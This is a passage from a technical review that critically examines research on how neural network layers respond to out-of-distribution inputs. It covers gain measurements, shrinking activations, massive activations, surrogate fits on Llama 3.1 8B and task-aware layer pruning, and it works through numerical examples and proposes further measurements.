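News sentences and patents are very different, so separating them is a fairly easy test. Jelenić and colleagues also tested two smaller shifts. In the first, they trained the models on half of the newsgroup topics and used the other half as OOD data. The last layer's gain gave an AUROC of 61.6 for RoBERTa and 62.5 for ELECTRA. A detector based on the classifier's confidence did better, at 69.5 and 63.2.

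In the other test, models trained to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences did the same task on customer reviews of businesses from Yelp. The gain gave an AUROC of 62.7 for RoBERTa and 59.4 for ELECTRA, compared with 54.3 and 43.0 for the confidence detector. However, the models judged the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews. RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 87.7 to 94.1, and ELECTRA's from 88.6 to 95.1. The last layer was therefore somewhat more sensitive on texts that the models handled better. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are easier because they are longer and contain more clues.

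The method gave mixed results on images. The ID data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and the OOD data were photographs of house numbers and of bean plants. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection and then fine-tuned behaved like the text models, with AUROCs from 89.1 to 99.6 at its last layer.

In ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks trained from scratch, the last layer's gain was a poor detector of unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was between 49.5 and 50.5, about chance, in six of the eight tests. In the other two, where ResNet-34 received the bean photographs, the AUROCs were 14.2 and 23.5, so the familiar images usually had the higher gain. The average over the layers still gave AUROCs from 78 to 87.

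Jelenić and colleagues point out that training from scratch changes the lower layers more, while fine-tuning mainly changes the upper ones. This would explain why the differences appeared in other layers of the ResNets, but not why the result for the last layer reversed on the bean photographs. Because the transformer and the ResNets differed in both architecture and training, we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered.

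### Activations that shrink and predictions that drift

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured size instead of sensitivity. They trained convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, using eight datasets, and tested them on shifted versions of the data. To measure how different each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. As the shift grew, the networks' predictions became more alike and usually moved towards one constant answer.

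That answer was close to the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If ten classes are equally common, the network drifts towards giving each a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues tested a small MNIST network on rotated digits and a 20-layer residual network on noisy CIFAR-10 images. At each layer they measured the length of Wφ, where φ is the activation entering the layer and W is the layer's weight matrix. In the later layers, Wφ became shorter as the images became less familiar, and the difference grew with depth. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. The trends persisted in smaller networks with batch or layer normalisation.

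Their explanation is that training produces weight matrices that act strongly along only a few directions, and that the activations of familiar inputs point along these directions while those of unfamiliar inputs point partly in others. For example, the weight matrix diag(3, 0.1) maps a familiar activation (1, 0) to a vector of length 3, but maps an unfamiliar activation of the same length, (0.1, 0.995), to a vector of length 0.32. If the layer then adds a bias vector of length 1, the bias is a third as long as the familiar signal but about three times as long as the unfamiliar one. After several such layers, the output for an unfamiliar input depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

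Two further results support this account. As the shift grew, a smaller share of an activation's squared length lay along the leading singular directions of the next weight matrix. When the researchers set the activation at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output closely matched the best constant answer.

### What the low-rank theorem covers

Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified two-class network with ReLU units and no biases, modelling training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If a smaller network can separate all the training examples by a fixed margin, a deeper and wider one ends up with weight matrices close to rank one. At each layer, an activation must then point along a single direction to keep the output large. If the average size of unfamiliar activations along that direction is at most ε at any one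 layer, the average size of the final output is at most about a constant times ε, plus a remainder that doesn't depend on ε.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar activations miss this direction because training never adjusts the network to such inputs. Their measurements support this for the shifts they tested, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections or normalisation.

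It also doesn't show whether the network damps perturbations. In the extreme case where every weight matrix has rank one, the output is a fixed number times vᵀx as long as vᵀx keeps its sign, where v is the only input direction that matters. An unfamiliar input with a small vᵀx gives a small output, but the gain is the same as for a familiar input, because a change of 0.01 along v moves both outputs by the same amount. In the two-dimensional example, a change of 0.01 along the first axis moves both outputs by 0.03. The unfamiliar output is more sensitive relative to its length, because 0.03 is almost 10% of its length but 1% of the familiar output's length.

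### Shifts that make activations longer

Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. In the first, an attack on an MNIST classifier changed each image slightly in the direction that would most increase the error. The attacked images produced longer activations than the originals in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant answer. The researchers suggest that the attack aligns activations better with the weights. In the example above, changing the activation (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) lengthens the output from 3 to 4.5.

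The second exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs reduced the activation norm at the layer Kang and colleagues examined, as expected. Adding scattered black and white pixels increased it, and the network predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues think the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise strengthened a feature the network already used. Both exceptions show that the activation norm depends on how the change lines up with the weights, not only on how unfamiliar the input is.

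The confidence results of Jelenić and colleagues provide an independent check on the drift in predictions, but not on its cause. If OOD texts push a classifier towards the class frequencies, it should be less confident on them. This was generally true for the very different texts, where the confidence detector's AUROC ranged from 70 to 97. On the Yelp reviews, however, ELECTRA's AUROC was 43, so it was usually more confident than on the film reviews it had trained for. This is not a strong counterexample, because the shift was smaller and the Yelp reviews gave the model clearer evidence, but it does show that a change of source need not produce the drift.

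Kang and colleagues' test on text is weaker than their tests on images. For product reviews by new users, they kept only the OOD reviews that the model misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant answer.

The drift can be useful if the constant answer is safe. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible decision about a CIFAR-10 image, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Naming the same class for every image gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As they added noise to the images, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because its predictions drifted towards the class frequencies, which do not favour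 declining.

### Feature matrices with a larger leading singular value

A different measurement seems to contradict the shrinking activations. In a convolutional network, a late layer's activation for one image can be written as a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the image. Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, observed that this matrix tends to have a larger leading singular value for OOD images than for ID ones. Their OOD detector subtracts the leading component before scoring the image.

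These are the singular values of a matrix of activations, not of a Jacobian, so they don't measure gain. The leading singular value can also rise while the activations as a whole get smaller. Suppose an ID image gives the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) at two positions. The matrix has singular values 3 and 3, and its Frobenius norm is about 4.24. If an OOD image gives (2.5, 0) at both positions, the singular values are about 3.54 and 0, and the Frobenius norm is about 3.54. The leading value is higher because both positions now have the same activation vector. A larger leading value can therefore reflect less variety across the image, larger activations, or both.

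### Effective rank on photographs and on noise

Chung and Kim tested whether a vision encoder's effective rank predicts how well it represents the arrangement of objects. For each of 26 encoders, they computed the effective rank of the Jacobian from the image to the encoder's output as the participation ratio of the raw singular values. The encoder then had to match a picture to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

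Effective rank on ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on this task. When they repeated the measurement on images of random Gaussian noise, the correlation was 0.62. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on realistic images, but individual encoders changed considerably:

| Encoder | What it was trained to do | Effective rank, photographs | Effective rank, noise | Accuracy |
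|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | Produce uncorrelated output features | 28.8 | 29.4 | 44.6% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B) | Match another version of itself | 24.2 | 14.5 | 30.2% |
| MoCo v3 | Tell images apart | 16.3 | 24.4 | 22.4% |
| MAE (ViT-B) | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 27.9 | 19.1 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt Base | Predict labels | 18.7 | 7.0 | 14.6% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Match images with captions | 20.8 | 18.3 | 13.8% |

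Effective rank was lower on noise than on photographs for 21 of the 26 encoders, and the average fell from 21.9 to 18.4. The rank correlation between the encoders' order on photographs and on noise was only 0.52, although Chung and Kim describe the order as well preserved. The rank correlation between effective rank on noise and accuracy was 0.38, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chung and Kim caution that measurements on unrealistic images may not reflect behaviour on realistic ones.

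The accuracy figures also limit what we can conclude from the correlation. Only five encoders scored above 25%, and the highest two, Barlow Twins and VICReg, were trained with similar objectives. Part of the correlation therefore comes from differences among encoders that did worse than guessing.

Chung and Kim's effective rank measurements show how evenly an encoder spreads its sensitivity over directions, but not how strong that sensitivity is. A lower effective rank on noise could mean that the strongest direction has become more sensitive, that the others have become less sensitive, or both. The measurements therefore don't show whether the encoders amplify noise images more than photographs. Reporting the largest singular value as well would help to answer that.

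They also tracked the effective rank across the layers, using noise images. In Barlow Twins it stayed high throughout. In CLIP and DINOv2 it fell sharply in the middle blocks, briefly reaching about 4 in DINOv2 before partly recovering. In MAE it stayed high until it fell at the final projection. Comparing two encoders at one layer could therefore give a different answer from comparing them at the output.

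### How activations can shrink while gain rises

Normalisation is one way the shrinking activations reported by Kang and colleagues could produce the higher gain that Jelenić and colleagues measured. RMSNorm's Jacobian is inversely proportional to the length of its input, so if an unfamiliar input halves the activation's length just before an RMSNorm layer, the layer's gain doubles. None of these studies measured activation length and layer gain on the same inputs, so this mechanism is untested in their networks.

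The drift towards a constant answer can also make the class probabilities more sensitive, because the softmax responds far more strongly to a change in the scores at 60% confidence than at 99%. This could explain some of what Novak and colleagues saw away from the training digits, but not the results of Jelenić and colleagues, whose layer measurements exclude the final softmax.

Neither mechanism guarantees a higher gain. An unfamiliar input can also switch off ReLU units that familiar inputs switch on. This makes the scores less sensitive, and the total effect on the probabilities depends on whether the softmax offsets this. Activations with smaller norms don't raise the gain of a layer without normalisation unless they also change its Jacobian.

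The evidence is stronger for larger shifts. Measured sensitivity was higher in most cases for very different inputs, such as random images for a digit classifier or general text for a patent classifier, with the ResNets' last layer as the main exception. For smaller shifts in text, gain separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than chance, and for the Yelp reviews the higher gain came with better accuracy.

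## Measuring a language model's layers on near and distant subjects

Sharma and colleagues measured the same language-model layer on exam questions from two subjects. On mathematics questions, the layer made a typical token's activation slightly longer. On religion questions, the gain appeared to be about seven times as high, and almost all of the layer's effect lay along one direction. This is the most direct evidence that distribution shift makes some layers amplify their inputs, but it comes from only a few fits.

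### How the comparison worked

The researchers trained the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B for three passes over 25,000 worked mathematics problems. They then compared mathematics and religion questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. They call mathematics near-ID and religion far-OOD. For a given layer and subject, they recorded each token's activation x entering the layer and y leaving it. They fitted a separate surrogate W to the activations for each subject, although the layer's weights are the same for both.

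They summarised each fit by the stable rank of W − I, which describes the layer's departure from the identity, and by the surrogate's norm gain, ‖Wx‖/‖x‖. The extended results cover five combinations of layer and subject:

| Subject | Layer | Did pruning remove it? | Median norm gain | Middle 90% of norm gains | Stable rank of W − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | No | 8.49 | 1 to over 600 | 1.02 |
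| Religion | 25 | Yes | 1.09 | 0.95 to 1.30 | 1.11 |
| Mathematics | 3 | No | 1.22 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 8 | No | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.06 | 105.6 |
| Mathematics | 21 | Yes | 1.08 | 1.00 to 1.14 | 125.9 |

The pruning column refers to a search that deletes whole layers as long as each deletion improves accuracy on a chosen test, here MMLU.

At layer 3, the largest singular value of W − I accounts for about 3% of the sum of squared singular values on mathematics and about 98% on religion. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the layer makes a harmless refinement on mathematics but acts as a high-gain, low-rank amplifier on religion.

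### What the layer 3 figures imply

If some token has a norm gain of 600, the largest singular value of W − I is at least 599, because the identity contributes at most 1 to the gain. The median token has a norm gain of 8.49, so (W − I)x is at most 9.49 times as long as x. The cosine between that token's activation and the direction W − I amplifies most is therefore at most 9.49/599, or about 0.016, which is about the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

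A typical religion token could therefore get its high gain entirely from the very large singular value, without being any more aligned with the amplified direction than a random vector is. Only the tokens in the tail, with gains in the hundreds, must be strongly aligned with that direction. So it matters a great deal whether the singular value describes the layer or a few unusual tokens in the sample.

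If the median gain were real, the third of 32 layers would make the activations of half of the religion tokens at least 8.49 times as long. This would require an update at least 7.49 times as long as the input, a remarkably large change for one layer.

Stable rank also seems to depend more on the subject than on the layer. Both fits on religion have a stable rank near 1, while all three on mathematics are above 30. Layer 25 has a stable rank of 1.11 on religion but hardly changes the length of most tokens. The religion sample might produce low-rank fits for reasons unrelated to amplification, such as having fewer tokens or a few extreme ones. Fitting layers 8 and 21 on religion, and layer 25 on mathematics, would help to test this.

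### Whether these layers are the harmful ones

Layer 3, the only layer that the paper measures on both subjects, is the strongest amplifier in the data. The pruning search keeps it, and although the paper's lists of removed layers differ slightly, none includes layer 3. The two removed layers in the table don't stand out for their gain, with medians of 1.08 and 1.09.

This doesn't disprove the explanation. The model might need layer 3 for other reasons, so removing it would do more harm than good even if the layer amplified religion tokens. The greedy search also optimises accuracy on the whole test, and religion is only one of MMLU's subjects. But to support the claim that harmful layers are high-gain amplifiers, at least one removed layer would need a much higher gain on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and the published table doesn't contain one.

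The paper treats mathematics questions from MMLU as near-ID in its surrogate analysis but lists them as OOD in its accuracy table, with the same 36.7% score that the text gives for all of MMLU. If that score is for mathematics alone, the model did badly on the subject where the surrogates show little amplification. The table has no separate score for religion, so it doesn't show whether the model did worse on that subject, where layer 3 appeared to amplify more.

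### A score for one-sided expansion

Because the removed layers have median gains so close to 1, Sharma and colleagues looked at the shape of the distribution as well. Layers 8 and 21 look similar on mathematics if we compare only their medians, 0.99 and 1.08. But layer 8 shortens about as many tokens as it lengthens, and layer 21 lengthens nearly all of them. The researchers express this as a score,

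S = [P(g > 1) − P(g < 1)] / [P(g > 1) + P(g < 1)],

where g is a token's norm gain and P is the proportion of tokens. A layer that lengthens every token scores +1, one that shortens every token scores −1, and a balanced layer scores 0. Layer 21 scores about +1 and layer 8 about 0. Sharma and colleagues argue that unfamiliar activations are already longer than familiar ones in the late layers, and that layers which lengthen every token compound the difference.

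Two results in the same table weaken this argument. On mathematics, layer 3 shortens at most about 5% of tokens, so its score should be about 0.9 or higher, yet the search kept it. On religion, layer 25 shortens at least 5% of tokens by 5% or more, so its score can't exceed 0.9, yet the search removed it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked whether the score separates the other removed layers from those the search kept.

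The score for layer 21 also comes from mathematics questions alone. To show that a layer adds to the mismatch between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, we would need its gain on both. For example, if familiar activations have length 10 and unfamiliar ones have length 12, a layer that lengthens both by 8% gives 10.8 and 12.96. The absolute difference grows from 2 to 2.16, but the unfamiliar activations are still 1.2 times as long. Expansion is also common in Pre-Norm networks such as Llama.

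### How far apart the tokens are

Sharma and colleagues also measured, at each layer, the distance between a prompt's final token and the tokens before it, and called the resulting curve a distance profile. They measured it first in a small transformer that they trained from scratch, because they knew exactly what counted as familiar to that model.

The small model had 12 layers and learned to infer a straight line, y = ax + b, from example points in its prompt. During training, a and b lay between −1 and 1. On lines with a and b between 1 and 2, the median distance rose to about 385, far above the value for familiar lines, and the difference grew through the middle layers. When Sharma and colleagues trained a second model on the range from 1 to 2 and tested it on the range from −1 to 1, the unfamiliar lines gave shorter distances than the familiar ones. They conclude that the relevant signal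 is a mismatch with the familiar profile, whether the distances are longer or shorter.

A simpler explanation is that distances follow the size of the numbers in the prompt. The inputs x are uniform between −1 and 1, so the mean square of y is (4/3)E[a²], where E[a²] is the mean square of a. The root-mean-square size of y is about 0.67 for the lower range of coefficients and 1.76 for the higher one, 2.65 times as large. The model turns each number into a vector with a learned projection, so larger numbers can put the tokens farther apart from the start. In both experiments, the lines with larger coefficients gave longer distances, whichever set was unfamiliar.

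A layer that doubled every distance would also double the absolute difference between unfamiliar and familiar distances, so a difference that grows with depth doesn't show that the network responds differently to unfamiliar inputs. Plotting the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar distances would show whether a layer stretches unfamiliar inputs more or scales all distances equally.

The researchers tested the language model on 200 prompts from MATH500 and 200 from MMLU. The profiles diverged after layer 14, and MMLU's distances stayed larger through the final layer. This held for both average and median distances, and a few extreme tokens can't explain the difference in medians. It also held when the researchers measured distance as the sum of absolute differences between coordinates.

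But the two tests differ in format, length and subject, and the model had apparently trained on one of them. The training set included the 500 MATH500 problems, each repeated ten times. If the comparison used those same problems, the model had already trained on each about 30 times. The profile measured on the familiar test would then reflect memorised problems, not just familiar kinds of problem.

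The paper's other measurements suggest that some of the difference may have existed before the mathematics training. In what appears to be the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, a related distance measure was already much lower for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than for BigBench, which covers varied tasks. Measuring MATH500 and MMLU in the same model before its mathematics training would show how much of the difference the training caused.

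The profiles also provide a rough check on layer 3. If that layer lengthened typical religion tokens more than eightfold, distances in religion prompts should jump there, not after layer 14. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 200 MMLU prompts were about religion, so the jump might not show in an average over all of them.

### What the fit could have got wrong

Sharma and colleagues say the surrogates, which are not Jacobians, approximate the layers only on the evaluated data. Their formula has no intercept, and the paper does not report how many tokens each fit used or the prediction error on tokens left out of the fit. These details may be in the linked code repository.

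A linear map fitted to too few varied tokens can show amplification that the layer doesn't have. Suppose a two-dimensional layer maps (1, 0) to itself and (1, 0.001) to (1, 0.011), changing the second coordinate by only 0.01. The linear map W that fits both tokens exactly is diag(1, 11), so W − I is diag(0, 10), with a stable rank of 1. The norm gain is almost exactly 1 on both sampled tokens, but the fit predicts that a new token (1, 1) maps to (1, 11), a norm gain of about 7.8.

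The same could happen in 4,096 dimensions if the religion sample barely varied along some directions. This would inflate the gains only for tokens that were not in the fit. Sharma and colleagues call their measure "on-data" gain, which suggests that they used the same tokens to fit the map and to measure the gain, but only the token count and the held-out error can rule the problem out.

### Massive activations as a rival explanation

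Language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these appear within a single early layer, such as the second in LLaMA2-7B, and stay nearly constant until the last few layers. They occupy fixed coordinates and mostly belong to the first token or to delimiters such as full stops, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026).

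A few such tokens can make a model's activations look low-rank. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the entropy of LLaMA3 8B's activations, a measure of how many directions they occupy, normally fell to 0.02 bits. It stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when the first layer's feed-forward output was deleted for the start token, a marker at the beginning of every text.

The same tokens could distort a fitted surrogate. Suppose each question has one start token, whose activation the layer lengthens by R times the length of an ordinary activation, always in the same direction e. Least squares then adds a term R e wᵀ to W, where w is the vector that best predicts 1 for start tokens and 0 for all others. Let there be K start tokens and N others, and let w predict the value h for every start token. Least-squares errors are orthogonal to the predictions, so the squared predictions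 over all tokens sum to Kh. The start tokens account for Kh² of this, which leaves Kh(1 − h) for the others. The fit therefore gives ordinary tokens a false extra output with a root-mean-square length of

R √(K h(1 − h)/N).

With R = 300, 100 ordinary tokens for every start token and h = 0.9, this is 300 × √0.0009 = 9. The surrogate would lengthen ordinary tokens about ninefold even if the layer hardly changed them, and W − I would be almost rank one. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the reported results for layer 3 on religion. If w separated start tokens from the others perfectly, h would be 1 and the false gain would vanish, but W − I would still have the huge singular value.

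### Where the large activations begin

This explanation works only if the large activations begin at layer 3. If they began earlier, the start token's vector would have about the same length before and after layer 3. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the values the middle blocks add to the affected coordinates are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the large values already there.

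Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the activations to one layer in each of ten models, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold. It was layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-following version, which Sharma and colleagues trained further, so in both models it comes after layer 3.

Other work on the closely related Llama 3 8B places the origin earlier. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* places it in the first layer, and *House of Cards* (2024) traces it to a feed-forward block in layer 2. These estimates differ too much to locate the origin in the mathematics model, and papers don't all number layers the same way, but neither estimate places it in layer 3.

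The explanation must also account for the difference between subjects. Shi and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-4B, on question answering, mathematics, logic and open-ended text, with inputs from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens, and the large activation always appeared at the same layer. *House of Cards* found that the start token always has massive activations in Llama 3 8B. If the inputs for both subjects included that token, both fits at layer 3 should have a huge singular value, but the mathematics fit has a stable rank of 33.9.

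A difference in how the researchers prepared the two sets of text could explain this. In Mistral-7B, the large activation is on the start token if there is one, and otherwise on the first full stop. A fit that included start tokens for religion but not for mathematics would compare different kinds of token. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, so the simple form of the massive-activation explanation fits the published evidence poorly, though a different choice of tokens could still make it plausible.

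### Large outputs without high sensitivity

The layers that create massive activations do enlarge their inputs along very few directions, so they are genuine examples of low-rank growth. Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism in Llama 2 7B. For the tokens in question, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block leaves its input almost unchanged. The block then multiplies two linear functions of the same input, which makes its output quadratic. In the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

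λ(s·h)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction that these coordinates nearly share, and λ is a large constant for each coordinate. RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of entries, so the output equals λd cos²θ, with θ the angle between h and s. In 4,096 dimensions, an input with a cosine of 1/64 gives an output of λ. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λ. This is how a few tokens can grow enormously while the rest are almost unaffected.

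The formula also shows that the token with the greatest norm gain can be one of the least sensitive to a small change. Differentiating the formula shows that a small change in θ changes the output by λd|sin 2θ| times as much. Dividing this factor by the length of the activation before normalisation gives the gain for a small perturbation in the plane of h and s, at right angles to h. This gain is zero at θ = 0, where the output is largest, and greatest at 45 degrees, where the output is half its maximum.

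Massive activations can also be useful to a model, so growth in size is not evidence of harm, even when it is hundreds of times greater for one token than for the others. When Shi and colleagues set the first token's largest coordinates to zero in a version of Qwen3-4B they had trained further, the model's score on the ARC-C science questions fell from 86.7% to 29.1%.

### Measurements that would settle it

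The quickest check needs no fitting. The real norm gain, ‖y‖/‖x‖, requires only the recorded activations, and its median over religion tokens would show whether layer 3 does lengthen a typical token. A few more fits would separate the possible explanations:

| Check at layer 3 on religion | If the layer lengthens typical tokens | If a few huge activations distort the fit | If the sample barely covers some directions |
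|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the real ‖y‖/‖x‖ | About 8.5 | Near 1, with a few very large values | Near 1 |
| Fit again without start tokens and other extremes | Surrogate gain stays high | Surrogate gain falls towards 1 | Little change |
| Fit again on many more questions | Gain stays high | Little change | Gain on new tokens falls towards 1 |
| Predict tokens left out of the fit | Accurate if the layer is close to linear | Poor for ordinary tokens | Poor |

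Each fit should include an intercept and use the same number of tokens from each subject. Fitting two random halves of the religion questions separately would show how much the stable rank varies by chance. Applying the matrix from one subject to tokens from the other would show whether the two matrices give different outputs for the same activations or differ only because they were fitted to different samples.

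If the real gain is about 8.5, layer 3 does make unfamiliar activations longer, but its sensitivity is still unknown. Measuring it requires Jacobian-vector products at individual tokens, with the same relative step sizes and random directions for both subjects, and power iteration for the worst-case gain. The measurements should cover all 32 layers on both subjects, since the hypothesis concerns harmful layers in general. They should also include several more subjects with questions of similar length, and the model before its mathematics training.

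## Removing, rescaling or retraining layers that amplify

A layer can have high gain on unfamiliar inputs without causing errors, because later layers may not respond to what it amplifies. The direct test is to lower the layer's gain, keep the rest of the network fixed, and measure whether accuracy on unfamiliar inputs improves. Changing only the gain is hard, because deleting or weakening a layer also changes other things.

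### How to test whether the gain is to blame

Over a set of inputs with mean m, a layer's residual update is roughly

u(x) ≈ b + K(x − m),

where b is the average update and K is a matrix that describes how the update varies with the input. Only K affects the layer's response to a perturbation. The vector b shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose K is zero, so the layer passes every perturbation on unchanged, but b points in a direction that makes a language model favour the wrong kind of answer. Deleting the layer would then improve accuracy even though the layer amplifies nothing.

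Two experiments can distinguish these cases. Let u(x) be the layer's update and ū its average over the unfamiliar inputs. The first experiment replaces u(x) with ū + α(u(x) − ū) and lowers α from 1 to 0, which weakens the layer's response to differences between inputs but keeps the average update. The second replaces u(x) with αū + (u(x) − ū) and lowers α in the same way, which removes the average update but keeps the response to differences. If only the first raises accuracy, amplification is the better explanation.

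Researchers must choose the layer using one set of questions and measure accuracy on another, since a layer chosen because its removal helped on some questions will tend to look harmful on those questions. Repeating the experiment on layers with ordinary gain also helps. If weakening those layers raises accuracy just as much, high gain isn't what makes a layer harmful.

### Deleting layers one at a time

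TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), which Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) presented in *TELL-TALE*, searches for harmful layers by accuracy alone, without measuring gain:

1. Delete each remaining layer in turn and measure the model's accuracy on validation questions from the target task. Deleting a layer means setting its residual update to zero.
2. Permanently remove the layer whose deletion gave the highest accuracy.
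3. Repeat until accuracy falls more than 8% below that of the original model.
4. Keep the most accurate version found along the way.

The search needs no retraining. For Llama 3.1 8B it took about one to three hours on one GPU, with 500 to 1,500 validation questions per task. The selected layers hardly changed once the search used at least 500 questions.

On GSM8K-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems, removing only layer 3 raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 39% to 59%. But when the prompt included eight worked examples, the intact model scored 60.7% and no deletion improved it. Worked examples don't change a layer's weights, so the deletion may have fixed a problem that the examples also fix, such as how the model sets out its answer.

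The model Lucie 7B scored 13% on the multiple-choice MMLU exam, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 54% after TALE removed eight layers. The test allowed only one token of output, so a reply that began with anything other than the answer letter counted as wrong. The score below chance suggests that the original model often failed to reply with a single letter.

Layer 3 is also where Sharma and colleagues found the strongest apparent amplification, on religion questions, in their mathematics-trained version of Llama. In the original model, deleting layer 3 helped on mathematics, where their surrogate showed little amplification. The two models have different weights, so these results don't contradict each other, but they don't support the idea that deletion helps where the gain is high.

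Naim and colleagues also tried other measures for choosing which layers to remove. When they used the cosine similarity between representations, the search removed two layers and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, fell from 79.5% to 58.5%. Choosing by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, also did worse than choosing by accuracy. Neither they nor Sharma and colleagues report choosing layers by gain, which would test the amplification hypothesis most directly.

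### Whether deletion helps only on unfamiliar tasks

Sharma and colleagues, an overlapping group, applied TALE to models that they had trained further on mathematics or on code. They found gains on OOD tests and none on ID tests:

| Model | Test | Intact model | After TALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | MATH500 (ID) | 87.5% | No deletion helped |
| | MMLU (OOD) | 36.7% | 44.1% |
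| | BoolQ (OOD) | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, mathematics | MATH500 (ID) | 94.0% | No deletion helped |
| | MMLU (OOD) | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| | BoolQ (OOD) | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | Code Alpaca (ID) | 55.0% | No deletion helped |
| | MMLU mathematics (OOD) | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| | MMLU college computer science (OOD) | 53.0% | 61.0% |

The small transformer that infers a straight line from example points gives a cleaner test, because its training distribution is known exactly. It was trained on lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, and no deletion helped on that range. On lines with coefficients between −2 and 2, TALE lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. The same pruning raised the error on the training range nearly 1,500-fold, from 0.000008 to 0.0118.

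A quarter of the lines in the wider range are familiar because both their coefficients are between −1 and 1. If the pruned model's error on those lines is 0.0118, its error on the other three quarters is about 0.042, compared with 0.054 for the full model. Deletion therefore reduced the error on unfamiliar lines by about 22%, compared with 15% over all lines.

But deleting layers didn't always help on unfamiliar inputs. With coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5, the full model's error was about 200 times its error on the familiar range, yet no deletion reduced it. Deletion began to help when the range widened to ±1.6. At ±10, TALE lowered the error from about 30.7 to 28.6. The pruned model was still poor, since always answering zero would give an error of about 44.

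The results for language models are harder to interpret. The 8B mathematics model had trained on the MATH500 problems, so its 87.5% may partly reflect memorised answers, which deleting a layer would probably damage. A fair in-distribution test would use new problems of the same kind.

Some earlier results from Naim and colleagues also conflict with the rule that deletion doesn't help on familiar tasks. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, TALE raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 50.9%. After they fine-tuned it for Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, removing seven layers raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.7%. Fine-tuning should have made these tasks more familiar to the model than MMLU is to a mathematics model, though perhaps not fully familiar.

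Larger shifts don't clearly produce larger gains. The 8B code model gained most on college computer science, which seems closer to code than the general mathematics questions, where it gained only 2.4 points.

### What choosing layers on the shifted task can explain

TALE uses labelled questions from the shifted task to decide which layers to remove, so it adapts the model to the new task by deleting layers instead of updating weights. A better score therefore shows that the model can do better with some layers missing, but not why.

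Picking the best of many deletions can also produce gains by luck. Suppose deleting any one of 32 layers changes whether the model is right on 5% of 500 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The score then varies with a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the best of 32 independent deletions would look about 2 points better by chance. Repeating the search with a different random seed doesn't remove this effect if the questions stay the same. Naim and colleagues report that their improvements held on alternative data splits, and gains of 20 points are far too large to be luck. Gains of 1 or 2 points need to be confirmed on questions that weren't used in the search.

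The value of deletion also depends on how else the same labelled data could be used. In the comparison by Naim and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B gave better results than deletion alone, with 85.0% against 56.7% on Winogrande and 63.6% against 59.9% on MMLU. Deletion before fine-tuning cut the training time by about 18.5% and slightly improved the result on Winogrande.

### Distances after pruning

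Sharma and colleagues explain the gains geometrically. In the mathematics model, removing layers 10, 21, 22, 24 and 25 reduced the distances between a prompt's last token and its earlier tokens on MMLU, bringing them closer to the MATH500 profile.

If pruning simply shrank activations, it should reduce distances in every experiment. A test of this used the second small transformer, which had learned lines with coefficients between 1 and 2 and was pruned for lines with coefficients between −1 and 1. In that model the unfamiliar lines gave shorter distances than the familiar ones, and pruning lengthened those distances. This is good evidence against the idea that pruning helps only by shrinking activations.

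It is weaker evidence that moving towards the familiar profile causes the improvement. In the reversed experiment, TALE kept only layers 3, 9 and 11 of the twelve. A network with a quarter of its layers computes something quite different from the original, and its distances could change for many reasons. Deleting nine layers at random would be a useful comparison. If many random deletions also moved the distances towards the familiar profile without improving accuracy, the distances would not explain the gains.

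### Weakening one layer gradually

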